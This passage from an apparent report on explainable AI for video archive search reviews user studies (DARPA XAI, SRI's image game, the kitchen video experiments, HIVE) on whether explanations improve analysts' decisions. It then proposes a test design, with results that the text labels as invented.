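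Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that the depot loaded a truck on 12 May. With the earlier figures for a date filter, a classifier and a human reviewer, the whole search finds about 65% of loadings, so it would miss this one 35% of the time. If the search finds nothing, and assuming she correctly dismisses any false alarms, the probability of a loading falls to

0.5 × 0.35 / (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 1) = 26%.

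That is "unlikely" under Directive 203. The search would have to find about 95% of loadings for the probability to fall to 5%, the top of the "almost no chance" range.

A whole month of empty results may be weaker evidence that the depot has closed than it seems, because misses are rarely independent. If an open depot would have loaded at least ten trucks in May, and the search missed each one independently 35% of the time, it would miss all ten less than once in 30,000 searches. But if the depot moved its loading to a gate without a camera, or began working at night, when the classifier does badly, the same cause would hide all ten.

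Before writing a claim based on an empty search, the analyst should run the why-not checks and limit the claim to what the results support. An empty search is no evidence about hours without footage or objects without a detector. Continuous, clear footage of an empty loading bay is much better evidence, and the analyst can cite it directly.

A careful report might read: "Searches of daytime footage from Gates 1 to 3 found no loading between 1 and 31 May. The archive has no footage from Gate 4 for that period, and the system often misses loadings at night." Whether the depot closed is a separate judgment that needs its own probability and alternative explanations. Directive 203 also calls for analysts to work with the people who collect information to fill critical gaps, so the analyst should request another source to make up for the missing Gate 4 footage, such as the weighbridge tickets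 for May.

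## Testing whether explanations improve analysts' decisions

A faithful explanation can fail to improve an analyst's decisions. She may ignore it, misread it, or treat its presence as a sign that the flag is right. To find out whether explanations help, researchers have to give people a task, show explanations to some of them, and compare the results.

Many studies ask users for their opinions of a tool, which is easier than measuring whether it improves their decisions. An earlier review, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, found that questionnaires in user studies mainly covered transparency, usefulness, usability, satisfaction and trust. An analyst could rate a tool highly on all of these and still report more false alarms because of it.

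### The DARPA programme's user studies

Gunning and Aha describe how DARPA planned to test its teams' systems, with the Naval Research Laboratory as independent evaluator. Each team would compare people who saw full, partial or no explanations from its system, and add a control group using a standard system that couldn't give explanations. The control group matters because a system designed to give explanations may make less accurate recommendations. If its recommendations are right 75% of the time and the standard system's are right 85% of the time, good explanations might help its users but still leave them making worse decisions than the control group.

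For the second phase, teams were originally going to use common test problems set by the evaluator, but DARPA dropped this plan because it saw more value in trying many approaches on many kinds of problem. The teams ran their own studies instead, and the laboratory scored each study's design, including its task, participants, hypothesis, data collection and analysis.

By the end of the programme in 2021, about 12,700 people had taken part. Researchers supervised about 1,900 of them, for example in person or by video call. The other 10,800 took part unsupervised, for example on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

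The individual experiments are more informative than the combined numbers because the teams used different tasks, systems and participants. Together, their results can't show which kind of explanation works best. A high design score means that a study could give a sound answer, whatever it found.

### SRI's image-guessing game

One of the programme's teams, at SRI International, turned image search into a game, which Ray, Yao and colleagues (2019) describe in *Can You Explain That?*. A program secretly picked one image from a set of similar ones. The player typed questions such as "How many people?", read the program's answers and guessed the image. The program often answered wrongly, so players had to decide which answers to believe.

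In the first version, about 60 people in six teams competed for cash. They chose from 20 images and could give up two extra points per question to see explanations. Players won 47% of the 157 games in which they used explanations at least once, and 28% of the 49 games in which they never did (p = 0.019).

The players chose when to use explanations, so other differences could account for much of this gap. One is practice, since 40 of the 49 games without explanations came from the first half (players used explanations in 61% of the first 103 games and 91% of the last 103). Longer games also gave players more chances to ask for an explanation. And some explanations listed objects in the secret image, so they supplied clues as well as reasons for an answer.

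The second version removed the choice. The researchers assigned 69 Mechanical Turk workers to four groups, and they played 1,469 games with five images each. One group saw attention maps, which resemble saliency maps and highlight the regions the program weighted most heavily. Another saw the program's answers to five related questions, a third saw both, and a fourth saw no explanations. Players in the first three groups alternated between five games without explanations and five with them. The program showed explanations for all five images, so they no longer revealed which one was secret.

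| Explanation | Games won with it | Games won by the same group without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention maps | 66.7% | 64.9% | 1.8 points |
| Related questions and answers | 71.5% | 64.5% | 6.9 points |
| Both | 69.0% | 63.3% | 5.8 points |
| All three groups | 69.3% | 64.3% | 5.0 points |

Adding the group that never saw explanations lowers the win rate without explanations to 61.9%, which is 7.4 points below the rate with them. The researchers' main figure is a difference of 8.1 points (p = 0.0015), measured over everyone's first five games. Both comparisons include people who never used explanations and may have been weaker players, so 5 points is the safer estimate. Attention maps alone had no significant effect, even by the researchers' more generous measure.

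Players with explanations also had a higher average score (6.52 against 5.97 out of 10), mostly because they won more often and a lost game scored zero. The researchers conclude from the higher score that these players needed fewer questions, but the difference per win was small. Dividing each average score by the win rate gives about 9.4 points per win with explanations and 9.3 without, or roughly one fewer question in every eight wins.

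Related answers probably helped because players could check them against the pictures. In one game, a player asked about a toilet. One image clearly showed a toilet, but the explanations suggested that the program had also detected one in another image, perhaps by mistaking a bathtub or sink for it. The player then asked about a sink and found the right image. An archive could similarly show its system's answers to "Is the tailgate open?" and "Is anyone carrying a box?" beside an item flagged as showing loading. If the system answers that the tailgate is closed, the analyst has a reason to examine the item more closely.

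Three other workers rated how correct each explanation was. Players who saw incorrect explanations won less often than they did without explanations. Correct explanations were not enough to raise the overall win rate. They helped most when the program's answers were mostly wrong. In those games, players did significantly better if they saw at least one reasonably correct explanation (p = 0.013).

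Players won more often when they had rated an explanation excellent, and they gave these ratings before they knew the result. This is some evidence that people can recognise a useful explanation. But a player who had already decided on an image might have rated the explanation highly because it supported her choice.

The game also differs from archive work in that exactly one of the five images was always right, so a player never had to decide that none of them was right.

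### Right and wrong explanations of kitchen videos

The system that the Dallas team built for cooking videos has had a more direct test. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity*, recruited 160 Mechanical Turk workers and asked each of them 20 yes-or-no questions about four videos, such as whether someone cut an orange on a plate. Everyone could play the videos. The workers were in four groups of 40:

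- The first group had no help from the system.
- The second saw the system's answers but no explanations.
- The third saw answers with the system's real explanations, which marked the relevant segments under the video and listed the actions, objects and places it had detected there.
- The fourth saw the same answers with explanations that belonged to other questions.

The researchers chose the questions so that the system was right on 16 of the 20. After each question, they showed the worker the correct answer.

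Workers with real explanations made fewer errors than those with answers alone (p < 0.05) and those with no help (p < 0.01), and were faster than both groups. Answers alone gave no significant improvement over no help. Workers with mismatched explanations made more errors than those with answers alone or no help, although the system's answers were just as accurate.

The workers with mismatched explanations also agreed with the system less often than anyone else, rejecting correct answers because the reasons made no sense. Nourani and colleagues call this under-reliance. Its opposite, overreliance, means accepting the system's output when it is wrong.

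That result may depend on how the researchers made the bad explanations. An explanation taken from another question is often visibly wrong. For example, it may highlight someone washing a carrot when the question is about an orange. A plausible but unfaithful explanation has no such obvious mismatch, so it might lead people to accept wrong answers instead.

Agreement with the system is a poor measure by itself. The system answered 16 of the 20 questions correctly, so a worker who got all 20 right would agree with it 16 times. A worker who accepted 13 of its correct answers and three of its four wrong ones would also agree 16 times, but would make six errors. Researchers need to report separately how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones.

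The workers then predicted how the system would answer 20 new questions. Explanations made no significant difference to their predictions. People can evidently use an explanation to check an answer without learning how the system works, which may be enough for an analyst reviewing one flag. Checking answers this way is less useful if she has to judge what an empty results page means.

### First impressions

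The same research group then ran an experiment closer to archive search. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI* (2021), Nourani, Roy and colleagues gave university students 30 cooking videos and asked them to determine whether the kitchen staff followed each of nine rules, such as "Carrots are only cut on rectangular cutting boards". The students could search for any combination of action, object and place, and the system sorted the videos into matches and non-matches.

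Four rules involved things the system detected well. It was over 92% accurate on each, according to *Investigating the Importance of First Impressions and Explainable AI with Interactive Video* (Nourani, Rahman and colleagues, 2020), an early report of the experiment. Four other rules exposed the system's weaknesses, including false matches and missed counterexamples, and the ninth checked that students were paying attention. About half the students started with the rules the system handled well, and the rest started with those that exposed its weaknesses. Only some students in each group saw explanations. The main analysis covers 110 students.

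Students who saw the strengths first made significantly more errors (F(1,106) = 6.55, p < 0.05). The researchers attribute this to overreliance, because an early run of good results made students too willing to accept bad ones later. Students who saw the weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated how well the system detected the easy things. The order accounted for only about 6% of the variation in errors that remained after allowing for the other factors.

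Explanations had no significant effect on errors or time, and they didn't cancel the effect of first impressions. However, students with explanations made fewer searches per rule. This could mean that they worked more efficiently or that they stopped looking sooner, and the error rates don't show which.

At the end, the students predicted whether the system would match particular video frames to a query. They were right 59.9% of the time with explanations and 60.1% without, compared with 50% for guessing, but those with explanations were more confident in their predictions. An analyst given explanations might also state too confidently what her system would have found.

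The two kitchen experiments used different tasks, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether explanations reduce errors. In the first, each question came with one video, and a good explanation pointed to the seconds that would answer it. In the second, a student had to choose the searches and consider all 30 videos. One missed video could disprove a rule, and explanations of matches don't help a student find it. The system also explained its non-matches, but only to students who opened them. The researchers counted wrong answers about rules, so their results don't separate errors caused by false matches from errors caused by misses.

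First impressions could matter more to analysts than to students. Nourani and colleagues report that in an earlier simulated task, people who knew the subject and started with a bad impression of the system trusted it significantly less, while novices adjusted their trust as they saw more results. They also cite a study by Schaffer and colleagues in which explanations helped people less familiar with the task but made more experienced people rely on the system too much. Results from crowd workers therefore may not hold for an archive's own staff.

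Early misunderstandings may also persist. *The Impact of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on Users' Information Processing* (Bauer and colleagues, 2023) reports that explanations change how people weigh information and what they believe about the subject, but that misconceptions can accumulate because of confirmation bias. A classifier retrained on analysts' corrections could learn these misconceptions. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025) raises this concern about order effects in systems that learn from people's feedback on explanations.

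Nourani and colleagues suggest guided training before people use a system for important decisions. Showing mostly the system's weaknesses should reduce errors from overreliance, while showing mostly its strengths gives users a better idea of what it can do. For an archive, a sensible compromise seems to be a training set with examples of both, such as daytime loadings that the system flags reliably and night loadings that it often misses, though the experiment didn't test a mixed order.

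### When explanations make people accept wrong answers

Explanations can appear to help merely by making people agree more often with a system that is more accurate than they are. Suppose people are right 70% of the time by themselves and the system is right 90% of the time. Anything that persuades them to accept more of its answers, even a meaningless diagram, will probably raise their accuracy.

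Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, note that earlier studies had found benefits from explanations only when the AI alone outperformed both the person alone and the person working with the AI. They therefore ran tests on three datasets with an AI about as accurate as people. People working with the AI did better than either alone, but explanations did not increase the improvement. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

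A similar effect would add mostly false reports in the hypothetical truck search, where the system flags 160 real loadings and 998 other clips. If explanations made the analyst 10 percentage points more likely to accept any flag, she would report 16 more real loadings and about 100 more false ones. A tool that improved decisions in an experiment where most recommendations were right could make them much worse in this search, where most flags are wrong.

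*HIVE* (2021) found the same problem with explanations of image classifications. In studies with nearly 1,000 participants, it compared Grad-CAM's saliency maps with explanations from three classifiers designed to be easier to interpret. BagNet scores small patches of an image separately. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree explain by example, comparing parts of the image with typical parts learned from training images. The explanations tended to make people trust predictions even when they were wrong, and those for right and wrong predictions were too similar for people to tell which predictions were right.

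Examples may still help. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023), which proposes a rival test, criticises how *HIVE* presented the example-based methods. *HIVE* grouped the example parts by class and hid how strongly each one matched, so participants didn't see the comparison as the classifier made it. *HIVE* also asked for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, which people can rate very differently. An archive that shows an analyst five similar training images should show how similar each one is, and test that display rather than rely on results from a different one.

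### When an explanation makes checking cheap

Explanations are more likely to help when they make a flag easier to check. If checking takes too long, analysts will accept or drop some flags without doing it. A short video snippet lets the analyst see the evidence herself, but with a saliency map on a truck she still has to watch the clip to see whether anyone loads it.

In the truck search, playing a 20-second snippet from every flagged clip takes about six and a half hours and lets an analyst consider all 160 real loadings. In the same time, she could watch only 386 full clips, which would contain about 53 of the loadings.

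The kitchen experiments partly support this argument. Real explanations made workers faster and more accurate, and students in the later experiment strongly preferred the highlighted video segments to the lists of detected objects and actions. In SRI's game, too, related answers that players could compare with the images helped more than attention maps.

But workers with mismatched explanations were also faster than those with none, and they made more errors. Faster work therefore doesn't prove that people checked anything. A snippet can also mislead analysts who do check it. For example, 20 seconds of people carrying boxes beside a truck may look like loading, while the rest of the clip shows that they are unloading it.

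To examine whether explanations inform analysts or just persuade them, an archive can log whether analysts play the snippet before deciding. If explanations increase acceptance mostly among analysts who don't play the snippet, they are persuading analysts. If analysts who play it reject more false flags and keep the correct ones, the explanations are working as intended. This comparison isn't conclusive because careful analysts may be more likely to play the snippet. The archive should therefore also require some analysts, chosen at random, to play it before deciding.

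### A test for an archive tool

Most of these experiments used novices, and the flags an analyst sees are far less reliable than the kitchen system's answers. The Pan experiment used working analysts but tested only descriptions of a search tool's limits. Most of the clips that NIST's judges saw contained the event. To learn whether explanations help its staff, an archive will have to test them on its own footage, with real targets as rare as they normally are.

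One week of footage in the hypothetical archive makes a suitable test set. It has 10,000 clips, of which 20 show a truck being loaded. The system flags 16 of these and misses four. It also flags 100 clips that don't show a loading. At a minute per clip, an analyst needs about two hours to review the 116 flagged clips.

To score the test, staff have to know which clips show loadings. Viewing all 10,000 would take about 167 hours. Staff could find most loadings faster by using records and several independent searches, but they would then have to treat the number of misses as a minimum.

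The test should include analysts working without the classifier, to show what the archive's ordinary search tools can do, and the classifier working alone, to show what analysts add. The most important comparison is between analysts using the classifier with explanations and without them, with the same flags, scores and page layout in both conditions. An analyst who completes more than one condition should see a different week of footage in each, because she would remember the clips. The order of conditions should vary between analysts, and evaluators should also analyze everyone's first session separately, since no earlier condition could have influenced it.

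These results are invented:

| Condition | Real loadings reported | Loadings missed | False reports | Analyst's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst without the classifier | 4 | 16 | 3 | 120 minutes |
| Classifier alone, reporting every flag | 16 | 4 | 100 | None |
| Analyst and classifier, no explanations | 13 | 7 | 3 | 116 minutes |
| Analyst and classifier, with explanations | 14 | 6 | 5 | 60 minutes |

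In this example, analysts with explanations take half the time and find one more loading, but they also make two more false reports. Ignoring the time saved, that is an improvement only if missing a loading is more than twice as bad as reporting a false one. Under the reporting rule used earlier, where a false report is three times as bad as a miss, the explanations make the result worse. They might still be worthwhile if analysts could use the 56 minutes saved to check their reports or look for missed clips.

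A single accuracy figure would hide all this. Analysts decide correctly on 94.8% of the flags without explanations and 94.0% with them, which looks like no difference. Someone who rejected every flag without looking at it would be right 86% of the time.

The test also needs many analysts because real loadings are rare. If 12 analysts complete both conditions that use the classifier, each condition has 1,200 decisions about false flags but only 192 about real ones. If the share of real flags that analysts report rose from 13 of 16 to 14 of 16, the increase would be less than twice its standard error. An 80% chance of detecting that increase would require about 33 analysts even if every decision were independent, and decisions by the same person rarely are.

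Filling the test with real loadings would reduce the number of analysts needed but change how they behave. People who find that half the flags are right will learn to accept them, and an explanation that is only persuasive could then appear useful. It seems better to run more sessions with loadings at their normal rate, or to use a set with extra loadings only for comparing displays before the main test.

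Two further conditions would help explain the result. In one, staff could show analysts only part of the explanation, such as the snippet without the written reason, to find out which part matters. In the other, staff could attach wrong explanations to some flags, as in the kitchen experiment. Swapping snippets at random would test whether analysts notice an obvious mismatch. For a harder test, staff could take false alarms that the classifier flagged because of a logo and show a reason that mentions the truck instead. If analysts accept more false alarms with that reason than with no reason, they are vulnerable to plausible but unfaithful explanations. Staff should correct these cases with the analysts afterwards and keep them out of any real report.

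Analysts should also state how confident they are in each decision. The students in the kitchen study became more confident without predicting any better, and an archive would want to know whether its explanations have the same effect. About nine in ten of the decisions an analyst makes with 90% confidence should be correct.

None of this tests explanations of why an item was omitted, because every decision starts from a flag. To test those, staff can choose 12 clips that are missing from a search for someone loading a truck, all for known reasons such as a wrong date, a duplicate rule, an absent detector or a low score. A few clips should have two causes, and a few others should be correctly omitted because nobody in them loads a truck. Half the analysts see only "No results found", and the rest see an explanation of why each clip is missing. The test should score whether analysts find every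 cause, whether their fix makes the search return the clip, and how many irrelevant clips the fix adds.

A harder task leaves out the known clip. The analyst searches a week of footage in which trucks were loaded at Gate 4 only at night and the system missed every loading. She then writes one sentence about whether anyone loaded a truck there. She may write that nobody did if she gets no why-not explanation, but a warning about night footage should lead her to say that the search can't rule it out, or to look for the weighbridge tickets. Staff should give other analysts a week in which Gate 4 was idle and the footage was clear, because a warning that makes people doubt every search that finds nothing wouldn't improve their decisions.
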